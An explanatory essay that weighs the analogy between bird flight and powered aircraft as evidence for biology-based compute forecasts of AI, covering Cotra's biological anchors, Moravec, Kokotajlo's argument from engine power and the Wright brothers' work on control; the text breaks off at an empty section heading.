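# Bird flight and powered aircraft as an analogy for forecasting AI from biology

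## What compute anchors are, and what it takes to fly

The comparison between bird flight and powered aircraft recurs in debates about forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters predict when AI will match human abilities by estimating how much computation a human brain does, or how much evolution did to produce one, and then asking when developers will be able to afford that much. Defenders of this method argue that aeroplanes arrived at about the time engines could deliver as much power per kilogram as birds' flight muscles. Critics answer that aeroplanes arrived when people had learned how wings work and how to steer, and that nobody could have predicted the date by studying birds. Judging between them takes some knowledge of how a biological quantity becomes a date for AI and what a machine has to do to stay in the air.

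### From brains to a date

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. A compute anchor is an estimate, based on biology, of how much compute AI will need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces such estimates to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 1988 Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

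The most elaborate version is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI ("TAI"), which is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model on many examples. This takes far more compute than running the finished model once. Cotra concentrated on compute partly because it seemed to be the scarcest input. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, several methods that succeeded in the 2010s had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers had bigger computers. Compute is also easier to measure than ideas, which have no standard unit.

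The starting point is the speed of the brain, which Cotra puts at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, gets this figure by multiplying roughly 10^15 synapses by about one firing per second and about one FLOP per firing. Plausible values range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

The lifetime anchor multiplies that speed by the time a person takes to get from birth to peak productivity. Cotra puts this at 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, so 10^15 FLOP per second gives a total of 10^24 FLOP. She thinks this is far too low. AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, had already used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, and if ten times as much were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have built it already. Machines also need more experience than people do, since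 a person would take about a hundred lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Cotra therefore raises the figure by a factor of about a thousand, gives less weight to amounts of compute that developers had already tried or could easily have afforded, and ends with a median of about 10^28 FLOP.

The evolution anchor is the total compute of all nervous systems since the first neurons, which appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each computing at 10^4 FLOP per second, her guess for a nematode worm. The product is 10^41 FLOP. On these figures, the worms together compute slightly more per second than all humans alive today.

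Cotra relies most on three estimates that lie between these extremes. They borrow the brain's speed rather than a biological total, and ask what it would cost to train an artificial neural network of about that size with the methods of 2020. She adds one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, to the brain's speed, partly because human-built machines have tended to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The model then runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is

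training compute = F × H × N

where F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, N is the number of training examples, and H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience in each example. N grows with the size of the model, roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, and Cotra's medians imply a value near 10^14.

Of the inputs, Cotra was least certain about H, which measures how long a learner has to wait to find out whether a change made it better or worse. In Alexander's illustration, that is a second for someone playing a slot machine and might be ten years for someone starting a company. Cotra splits H into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The medium horizon gives 10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Alexander's rounder figures for the three, 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, correspond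 to the shortest horizon in each range.

A sixth estimate, the genome anchor, keeps the brain's computing speed and the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra then weights each estimate by the probability that it describes the route that would work with the least compute.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
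|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's compute from birth to age 32 | 10^28 (10^24 before adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The compute of all nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
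| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

These figures do not yet give a date. Alexander estimates that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon model would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Every two to three years, algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for the same result. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

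As a rough calculation, if the price of compute and the amount needed for training both halve every two and a half years, each will have halved ten times by 2045, and the cost of training the medium-horizon model will have fallen about a millionfold, to some $300 billion. The budget will by then have reached its ceiling, which is a little over $400 billion if the American economy grows at 3% a year, so the model becomes affordable in about 2045. Cotra did this calculation with probability distributions over all the anchors. The anchors that require more compute pushed the median later, and the resulting forecast gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

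Estimates 17 orders of magnitude apart can still yield a usable date because the three trends compound. While budgets are doubling every two years, an error of a factor of ten in the compute requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years, and by about four once spending reaches its ceiling. When Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and altered both halving times, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The forecast is much more sensitive to an error in the yearly rates, because that error grows every year.

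Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2052, now looks too late. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year, when Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. Early in 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts she had made that January already felt "much too conservative". However, the argument about flight concerns the anchors themselves, and a wrong estimate of the rate of progress does not show that they were in the wrong place.

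### What keeps an aircraft up

A heavier-than-air machine needs lift, low drag, thrust and control.

Lift is the upward force of the air on a moving wing. It grows with wing area and with the square of the speed, so an aircraft with a small wing has to fly fast. It also grows with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, up to a point. Beyond that point, the flow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

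Drag is the air's resistance to the aircraft's motion. Some drag depends on the size and shape of the aircraft, including its struts and wheels as well as its wing. Producing lift also creates drag, because a wing holds itself up by pushing air downwards, and the moving air carries energy away.

Thrust is the forward force that opposes drag. A propeller produces it by driving air backwards, and the reaction pushes the aircraft forwards, as NASA's *Four Forces on the Flyer* explains. The wings hold the aircraft up, which is why gliders can fly without engines and an airliner's thrust can be much less than its weight. NASA's *Four Forces on an Airplane* gives the example of an airliner that weighs a million pounds and has engines with a combined thrust of 200,000 pounds, a fifth of the weight.

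Control is the ability to hold or change the aircraft's orientation: nose up or down, wings level or banked, heading left or right. The pilot also controls lift by tilting the nose, which changes the angle of attack. A gust that raises one wing can roll an aircraft into a dive unless the pilot or the aircraft's shape corrects the roll in time.

### How much power level flight takes

In steady level flight, lift L equals weight and thrust T equals drag D. Weight is the mass m of the whole aircraft times the acceleration of gravity g (9.8 metres per second squared).

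The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the lift a flyer gets for each unit of drag. A machine with an L/D of 10 meets one newton of drag for every ten newtons of weight it carries. Since lift equals weight,

T = D = m g / (L/D)

Power is force times speed, so pushing the aircraft along at speed V takes T × V. The engine has to supply somewhat more than that, because a propeller wastes part of its work in stirring the air. If the propulsive efficiency η is the fraction of engine power that ends up as useful push, the engine power P is

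P = m g V / ((L/D) × η)

with P in watts, m in kilograms and V in metres per second.

An imaginary light aeroplane, with round numbers for easy arithmetic, has a mass of 500 kg, flies at 30 metres per second, has an L/D of 10 and turns 75% of its engine power into push. Its weight is 4,900 newtons, so its drag is 490 newtons and the useful power is 490 × 30 = 14,700 watts. Dividing by 0.75 gives an engine power of 19,600 watts, or about 20 kilowatts.

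Treating the aeroplane as a glider gives the same result. With the engine off, and ignoring the drag of the idle propeller, it would descend one metre for every ten it travelled forward. At the same speed as before, it would sink at 3 metres per second. To keep the aeroplane level, the engine must make up for that lost height, which takes 4,900 newtons × 3 metres per second = 14,700 watts of useful power.

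The engine also has to be light enough to carry. Its power-to-weight ratio is the power it delivers divided by its own mass, in watts per kilogram. The term can also apply to a muscle, or to a whole aircraft or bird, and the numbers differ greatly. For example, a 20-kilowatt engine with a mass of 100 kg gives about 200 watts per kilogram of engine, but only 40 watts per kilogram of the aeroplane it flies. Suppose the designer of the imaginary aeroplane can spare 100 kg for the engine and keeps mass, speed and propeller the same while the wing and body get better or worse.

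| Lift-to-drag ratio | Engine power needed | Power-to-weight ratio of a 100 kg engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 kW | 390 W per kg of engine |
| 10 | 20 kW | 200 W per kg of engine |
| 20 | 10 kW | 100 W per kg of engine |

Doubling L/D halves the engine power an aeroplane needs. With everything else fixed, only the product of L/D and the engine's power-to-mass ratio matters, so an engine with twice the power for its mass makes up for an airframe with half the L/D. A designer can therefore compensate for a poor engine by improving the wing, or for a poor wing by waiting for a better engine.

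The trade has limits. The formula covers only level flight, and climbing takes more power: the engine must supply another 6.5 kilowatts for this aeroplane to climb one metre per second. A large, efficient wing also adds mass. In still air, no wing removes the need for some power, but an engine whose thrust exceeds the aircraft's weight can do without a wing, as a rocket does.

The formula does not include control. An aeroplane with ample power and a good wing can still crash within seconds if nobody can keep it level, and a bigger engine does not fix that. The formula also does not give a single power-to-weight ratio at which flight becomes possible, because the threshold depends on speed, L/D, the propeller and how much of the aircraft's mass the engine may take up.

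In the analogy, engine power stands for compute and bird muscle stands for the brain. Someone in the nineteenth century who had measured the power of a pigeon's breast muscle would have had an anchor like Cotra's, a number from nature that engines were improving towards. It would have given the right date if engines were the last thing missing and became good enough for flight at about the level of muscle. It would have been a poor guide if wings or control were also missing, or if flight needed a very different level of power.

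## The view that flight arrived when engines became strong enough

### Moravec and raw power

In 1976, Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford and had concluded that his computers were far too slow for the job. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) argued that a shortage of processing power was a major reason for AI's disappointing progress, and that most of his colleagues overlooked it. Twelve years later, he forecast human-level AI for 2010.

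Moravec began with animals, reasoning that if evolution reached intelligence several times by separate routes, engineers should be able to reach it too. He describes a film in which an octopus pulls the cork from a fishbowl to get at a lobster, though the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Birds outdo most mammals on some learning tasks, using parts of the forebrain that mammals do not have.

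He used flight as a precedent. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and in his account people had lacked the power. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the human-powered machines of the 1970s. With enough power, he wrote, "anything will fly", even a shingle (a thin wooden roof tile).

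He also thought that inventors learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from, and that after the first crude successes people needed only a few decades to outdo birds. He thought AI researchers were working in the opposite order. They already knew brute-force methods for most of their problems, but their computers could not run them. So they looked for methods that needed less computing, which might not exist, and he likened this to designing the best possible aeroplane from first principles. Faster machines would let them try rival schemes and see which worked, and the resulting crude programs could help to write better ones.

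Moravec estimated the shortage by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million pixels, renewed ten times a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each picture. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels. To keep up with a person, it would have to be faster by a factor of

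10 pictures per second × 1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 1.6 million

He then adjusted the estimate by a factor of ten in the computer's favor, because it could skip operations that a particular picture did not need. He also estimated the gap separately, using information theory, and again got about a million.

That number measures only how slow computers were. Moravec used the comparison with flight to argue that this slowness explained the field's troubles. In his view, researchers with a millionth of the power they needed were in Langley's position, and cleverness could not make up for the shortfall. He thought advances in electronics could close the gap within ten years. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed that a lack of computing power explained the field's troubles.

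Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) repeats the flight passage almost word for word but is more cautious about timing. In the earlier essay, the example of intelligent animals made him confident that people could match them "in short order". In the revised one, he expected it to take about as long as other technologies had. He also argued that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. That supports the claim that AI is possible but does not help predict when it will arrive. Birds were as good a proof of flight in 1500 as in 1900, so any date has to come from the trend in power.

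The ten years passed without human-level AI, but they were a poor test of Moravec's idea because researchers did not get the computers it called for. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), a year-end letter by a researcher who tests AI models, retells Moravec's later account of a "big freeze" from about 1960 to 1990, when the number of AI researchers grew but each still had a machine that ran only about a million instructions per second. Moravec gave that account in a 1998 paper, where he also put human-level thinking at about 10^14 instructions per second and expected affordable machines to reach it in the 2020s. The PDP-10 ran about a million instructions per second, so his new estimate put the gap at a factor of a hundred million, a hundred times what he had estimated in 1976.

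The opening part of the letter, "The Compute Theory of Everything", revives Moravec's aphorism. Albanie compares the symbolic AI researchers of the 1970s, who tried to write down knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand, to builders of ornithopters, or flapping-wing aircraft. He says the builders fussed over lift-to-drag ratios when the solution was "to strap a massive engine to a plank". His own evidence comes from computer vision research at Oxford, where he spent months designing specialised networks. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat them.

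That is good evidence that compute can beat careful design in computer vision, but not evidence about aviation. The plank is also a cruder idea than Moravec's, since Moravec expected people to refine their first bad aeroplanes, and nobody could steer a plank. Albanie takes from the 1998 paper the rule that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware. This rule has no threshold, so applying it doesn't require a comparison with a brain or a bird. Forecasting a date from biology requires the further claim that a machine will start to work at about the level of power found in nature.

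### Parity with bird muscle

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, claimed in January 2021 that flight arrived when engines became strong enough. His *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* begins with a dialogue between Shorty, who expects advanced AI soon, and Longs, who does not. Each speech about AI has a matching speech about flying machines.

| | AI | Flying machines in the late 1800s |
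|---|---|---|
| Shorty's starting point | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial ones could match them | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines could fly |
| Differences that worry Longs | Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial networks | Birds flap, while the machines have fixed wings and propellers |
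| Shorty's key variables | The size of the network and how long it trains | The power of the engine and its weight |
| Shorty's milestone | A network as big as a human brain, trained for a human lifetime | An engine with the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle |
| Puzzles that worry Longs | How brains learn from so little data | How birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing |

Shorty admits that many details will still need working out at the milestone and allows a few years for them. Longs replies that evolution needed billions of generations to work them out and that people may need a long search too. Kokotajlo copied the list of differences between brains and networks from a friend's comments on a draft, then rewrote it for birds. The AI milestone is essentially Cotra's lifetime anchor before she raised it, although Kokotajlo leaves open exactly how to calculate it.

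Kokotajlo then applies Shorty's method to the history of flight. His graph plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines by year, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. The engines' ratio rises over time, and the first aeroplanes appear at about the point where it reaches the bar. He reports that he guessed this before he had any data. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. During the second draft, he hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines.

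The guess deserves some credit because it would have failed if engines had passed bird muscle in, say, 1850 or 1930. But it is a weaker test than a forecast, because Kokotajlo already knew when flight had arrived when he chose the variable.

An appendix describes the gaps in the data. Nanjajjar focused on engines from before 1910 but could not find the power or weight of many of them. Most of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half of that weight, which would make the true power-to-weight ratios about twice as high, but he checked that the two highest steam points need no correction. The bar for muscle comes from a single species of bird. Nanjajjar found no sign that other species differ much, and Kokotajlo thinks a value half or twice as large would make little difference.

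The missing engines are the most serious of these gaps. The best engine determines when engines reach parity with bird muscle, so a single light engine that Nanjajjar missed could make that date years earlier. Kokotajlo is fairly confident that there was none, because he thinks the sources would have mentioned an engine that stood out from the others. The error with the locomotives matters less if the highest points are right, but it favours his conclusion because it makes early engines look weaker than they were.

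Kokotajlo's main historical claim rests on this graph. He had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and ran many experiments. He accepts that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but says they did not decide "which decade flight was invented in". In his view, engine power was the binding constraint, the only shortage whose removal would by itself have let flight happen sooner.

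One curve and one event cannot establish that engines determined when flight arrived. Other things improved in the same decades, including what people knew about wings, and a graph of any of them might also reach some natural benchmark around 1903. One would also have to show that good wings and controls already existed when strong enough engines appeared, or that inventors would have developed them quickly whenever the engines came.

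Kokotajlo expects the latter, because extra power makes the design problem easier. In AI, he says, compute can replace ideas in two ways. Researchers can use it to search for ideas, or they can build bigger models and train them for longer, so that they need fewer ideas. Similarly, an engine a hundred times as powerful for the same weight would let people fly with very simple and inefficient designs. The formula for level flight supports this as far as lift and drag are concerned. With such an engine, the imaginary 500 kg aeroplane could stay up at the same speed with a lift-to-drag ratio of 0.1 instead of 10, which is in the range of a shingle's. Kokotajlo claims that more power gives designers more workable designs to find, but not that it makes every design work. He says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with that engine.

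Kokotajlo's own example of an easy design was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. When the craft tips, its rotors tip with it, so their thrust does nothing to turn it back. The craft would have fallen over despite having more than enough power, a problem the formula for level flight leaves out. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake. In a later review of the post, he stood by his overall argument but wrote that the embarrassment had made him take more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

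### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

In his post, Kokotajlo mainly disputes a common argument for expecting AI to take a long time. According to that argument, the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give to a machine and that evolution needed ages to produce, so advanced AI must be far off. The graph is secondary, and his case against the argument does not depend on engines.

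1. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still have produced the complicated, efficient brains that people have.
2. A complicated brain is therefore about as likely if AI is easy to build as if it is hard.
3. An observation that is equally likely either way is not evidence for either.

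The last step is a rule of probability, which in terms of odds is

odds that AI is hard, after looking at the brain = odds before × P(complicated brain, if AI is hard) / P(complicated brain, if AI is easy)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Kokotajlo says "almost zero evidence", which allows for a fraction slightly above 1.

He spends most of his effort on the opening premise. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder, so evolution favours small brains with clever mechanisms. A childhood ten times as long would give a young animal many more chances to die, so evolution favours instincts that reduce the need for learning. Such refinements also require almost nothing extra, because selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. And an animal with a blank-slate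 brain, however capable, might not care about reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may be there to steer behaviour rather than to increase intelligence. Moravec had noticed part of this in 1976, when he wrote that neurons form efficient, clever assemblies because wasted neurons use energy.

Inventors built aeroplanes without fully understanding how birds fly. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide for miles without a wingbeat and could not explain it, since few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Kokotajlo adds that there is still no full aerodynamic theory of flapping flight.

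The argument convincingly removes one reason for thinking that AI is hard, but it gives no reason to think that a simple network would be enough. It also barely covers how long evolution took. One reader objected that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which suggests that intelligence is much harder to evolve. Kokotajlo replied that almost every component of intelligence, such as memory, imitation and learning from few examples, has evolved many times, even if only humans have the full set. This reply answers the objection only if combining the components was not the hard part.

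Kokotajlo thinks an argument from the brain can succeed, but someone who points to a property that brains have and AI lacks must show two things: that transformative AI needs the property, and that researchers will not find it soon after they can train large enough models for long enough. An argument from flapping would have failed the first test, because aeroplanes fly without it. Steering was clearly necessary, but he thinks inventors solved it quickly once they had the engines.

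He applies the test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The bad version of the argument is only that people learn from far less data than AI does, that this matters a great deal to people, and that AI must therefore be far off. He answers that aeroplanes work even though a bird as wasteful of energy would soon die.

The good version, which he based on an argument of Cotra's, is meant to meet both conditions. On this argument, data efficiency is necessary because the jobs that would transform the world, such as running companies, leading armies and designing chips, offer few examples to learn from. By the time a slow learner had mastered one of them, the world would have changed, and its mistakes would have been damaging. The argument's second part is that researchers will not achieve data efficiency soon. They have tried for decades, and although larger networks do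 learn from less data, on that trend they would still need more than people do even if they were several orders of magnitude larger. A computer search for a better method might take far too long, given how long evolution took.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument but was not persuaded. He had not checked its factual claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that control would take decades. In his reading of history, flying machines did not need that efficiency, and control turned out to be easy enough. His critics dispute the point about control, which he assumes without argument.

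The remark about energy may be true of early aeroplanes, but it is not true of aircraft in general. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compared a Boeing 747-400, a wandering albatross and a monarch butterfly by weight times distance per unit of energy, and found that they scored about the same. The 747 came more than sixty years after the Wright brothers, so the result fits Moravec's view that crude success comes first and refinement follows.

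In the comments, Kokotajlo strengthened the case against his own view by pointing out that a network that learns from less data also takes less compute to train. Even if transformative AI does not need data efficiency in the long run, AI that arrives soon probably does, because developers will not have enough compute to manage without it.

### Objections from readers

Kokotajlo calls the case of flight "weak evidence" that transformative AI will arrive at about the lifetime milestone. He asks for a wider study of inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature, since flight might not be typical.

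A reader proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. By Shorty's method, fusion power should have arrived when machines matched the temperature and pressure of the Sun. Machines have done so, but there are still no fusion power stations. Kokotajlo first suggested that control of the hot gas might be another key variable. A second reader argued instead that the Sun produces very little power for its volume, so a useful reactor has to far outperform it. Kokotajlo then concluded that fusion was not a counterexample, because the Sun doesn't do the job of a power station. That may be right, but it makes the method harder to use. A forecaster has to know in advance which natural systems do the same job as the machine, and the fusion example shows that it is easy to choose the wrong one.

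The second reader also distinguished two uses of a better engine. It can substitute for good design by letting a worse aeroplane fly, or it can aid research by letting inventors build and test more aeroplanes, which helps only if they have some idea of what to try. The reader's example was a machine that could place every atom exactly where its owner wanted. It would be a marvellous research tool, but its owner would still not know how to design a tiny robot that copies itself.

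Kokotajlo replied that AI is a favourable case, because AI systems run on computers and researchers can test more designs just by buying more compute. The reader answered that a search uses up the compute that made the brain a sensible comparison. If a brain's lifetime of work is 10^24 FLOP and researchers divide that among a billion designs, each gets 10^15 FLOP, or about one second of a brain's work. Kokotajlo answered that Shorty predicts success shortly after the milestone, not exactly at it. With a thousand times more compute, or 10^27 FLOP, researchers could give each of a thousand designs a full lifetime of training. Both agreed that a search that small would work only if researchers already had most of the hard ideas.

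Another reader accepted everything in the post about birds and planes but still expected transformative AI much later than Kokotajlo did. This reader preferred to estimate training compute from measured trends in how neural networks improve with size and data, as Cotra's neural network anchors do, and saw no good reason to use a human lifetime instead. Both accepted the argument from flight but disagreed about which anchor to use. With all the weight on Cotra's short horizon, this reader's version of her model gave a median of 2041, while Kokotajlo's gave 2031. Both had changed other settings too, so the ten-year gap does not isolate the effect of the choice of anchor.

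In the most damaging exchange, a reader asked how AI researchers can tell whether they are in the Wright brothers' position or that of Leonardo, who understood birds better than his contemporaries but had no chance of flying. Kokotajlo answered that they can tell by looking at the key variables. He placed AI in the era of the Wright brothers because the largest language model of the time was about a thousandth the size of the brain and models were growing fast. The reader objected that this assumes what it needs to prove, that people know enough about intelligence to identify the key variables. Leonardo, too, could have pointed to steadily improving wings. Kokotajlo agreed that the doubt should make forecasts less certain. He still believed that size and training time were probably the right variables, but said that he had not yet argued for this and that the best way to attack Shorty's argument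 would be to show that they are the wrong ones.

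## The view that flight arrived when people understood wings and control

### The Wrights' view of the problem

The inventors of the aeroplane thought the main obstacle to flight was control, not engines. In September 1901, a little over two years before their first powered flight, Wilbur Wright lectured to the Western Society of Engineers about the gliders he and his brother Orville had been flying in North Carolina. The published version, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright 1901), divides the difficulties of flight into building wings, producing and applying power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought inventors had largely dealt with wings and power. Once somebody worked out balance and steering, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance".

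Wilbur's evidence included an 8,000-pound machine, evidently the steam-powered one that Hiram Maxim tested in 1894, which had already lifted itself off the ground. Wilbur thought it failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Flight also no longer required an exceptional engine. The Wrights' latest glider weighed 240 pounds with its pilot and had 40 pounds of drag at 24 miles per hour, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6. Wilbur estimated that a powered version would need a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds, or about 100 watts per kilogram of engine. Several builders had already made engines with nearly twice that power for their weight.

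Octave Chanute, the engineer and glider builder who introduced the lecture, said that until recently engineers who looked into flight had soon given up because no engine was light enough. Over the previous fifteen years, the lightest steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10. The lecture is therefore good evidence that an inventor in 1901 needed control more than a better engine, but not that the same was true in 1885.

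Wilbur had held this view from the start. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright 1900), a letter written before he had flown a full-sized glider, he pointed to buzzards, which soar with hardly a wingbeat. "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge & skill," he wrote. He thought this was lucky, because human intellect gave people a better chance of matching birds' knowledge than of building a body as well made as theirs. Kokotajlo's milestone, parity with bird muscle, concerns the body rather than the knowledge and skill that Wilbur considered essential.

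In the lecture, Wilbur also explained why people underrated control. A bird balances so well that its skill doesn't show, so people who watch it suppose that flapping is the hard part. He compared flying to managing a falling sheet of paper, which turns over and darts about instead of settling to the floor. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who balanced by shifting his body, made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. But the glides were so short that he spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and the Wrights wanted to practise by the hour.

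### The programme of 1899 to 1903

Most earlier designers had tried to build machines that balanced themselves, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V. *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright) explains that the forces that kept such a machine level in calm air upset it in wind. The Wrights decided to build a machine that would not right itself and to give the pilot a way to balance it. They also rejected Lilienthal's method of shifting the pilot's weight, because that weight stays the same while the force of gusts grows with wing size and wind speed.

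Their solution was wing warping. The pilot twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a larger angle than the other, gets more lift and rises. The correcting force comes from the same wind as the disturbance, so the two grow together. Wilbur tried this in the summer of 1899 on a biplane kite with a five-foot span. According to *The Wright Brothers* (Culick 2003), a technical history by an engineer, the kite was the first flying machine that anyone could control about two axes by moving its surfaces. Warping made it roll, and a small horizontal surface tipped its nose up or down.

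The Wrights' 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing. According to Lilienthal's tables, a wind of 21 miles per hour should have held it up with a pilot aboard at an angle of 3 degrees. It needed about 25 miles per hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. The controls worked well, but strong winds were rare, so the Wrights got about two minutes of gliding instead of the hours of practice they had planned.

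In 1901, the brothers nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and curved the wings as deeply as those in Lilienthal's tables. The lift was "scarcely one-third" of what they had calculated. The usual method of calculation was

lift = k × S × V² × C

where k is the pressure of a wind of one mile per hour on a square foot of flat surface facing it, S is the wing area, V is the wind speed and C, taken from Lilienthal's table, compares the wing at a given angle with that flat surface. Wilbur concluded that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the accepted value of k was at least 20% too large and that Lilienthal's C for 3 degrees was nearly 50% too large. Together, these errors would reduce the true lift to about

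1/1.15² × 1/1.2 × 1/1.5 = 0.42

of the calculated lift. He thought that setting one wing above the other had cost a little more.

The deeper curve also made the 1901 glider hard to control. On its first trials it dived into the sand, and later the pilot needed the full power of the front rudder to keep it level. The brothers came to suspect that the cause was the movement of the centre of pressure, the point at which the lift effectively acts. According to the books, it moved forward as the wing's angle got smaller, and they had designed the front rudder on that assumption. To test this, they took off the upper wing and flew it by itself as a kite. In a light wind it pulled its cord upwards, but in a strong wind, which held it at a smaller angle, it pulled downwards, showing that the centre of pressure had moved backwards. After they flattened the wings, the glider responded well to its rudder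 again.

After that season, they stopped relying on other people's figures. In a wind tunnel at home in Dayton, they measured nearly 50 model wings at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. They found that a square plate met more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so odd that they almost doubted their measurements. To check it, they built a weather vane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If pressure rose with the angle, the vane would point straight into the wind, with each plate at 40 degrees. Instead, it swung aside until one plate stood at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50, as they had predicted from their tables.

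The glider trials had revealed another fault. Warping gave one wing more lift but also more drag. The drag slowed that wing so much that it sank instead of rising, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed fin at the back made this worse. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the warping. The pilot of the 1902 glider could therefore control roll, pitch and heading, which Culick considers the Wrights' greatest technical achievement. They made nearly 1,000 glides that autumn, some in winds of 36 miles per hour.

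The brothers also needed a propeller for the powered machine, and marine engineers had only rules of thumb for designing theirs. The brothers treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral, so that they could use their own wing tables. The theory took them months. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful push, about a third more than Maxim or Samuel Langley had achieved. By the formula for level flight, this gain reduces the engine power an aeroplane needs by a quarter. The engine took less thought, and they had one running on the test bench six weeks after they began to design it.

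On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They still could not fully control the machine. In 1904 and 1905, it sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* counts 154 flights at their field near Dayton in those two years, ending with flights of 24 miles.

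Kokotajlo assumes that inventors solved steering quickly once they had the engines. The Wrights worked in the opposite order, learning to control gliders before they added an engine. However, the whole programme took the two men about six years, and they ran a bicycle business for most of that time. Six years is not long for a forecaster who only wants to get the decade right. Culick thinks that only the Wrights saw how much of the control problem remained, but that someone else would have invented a successful aeroplane without them. The important question for forecasting is how much later that would have been.

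### What the Wrights learned from birds

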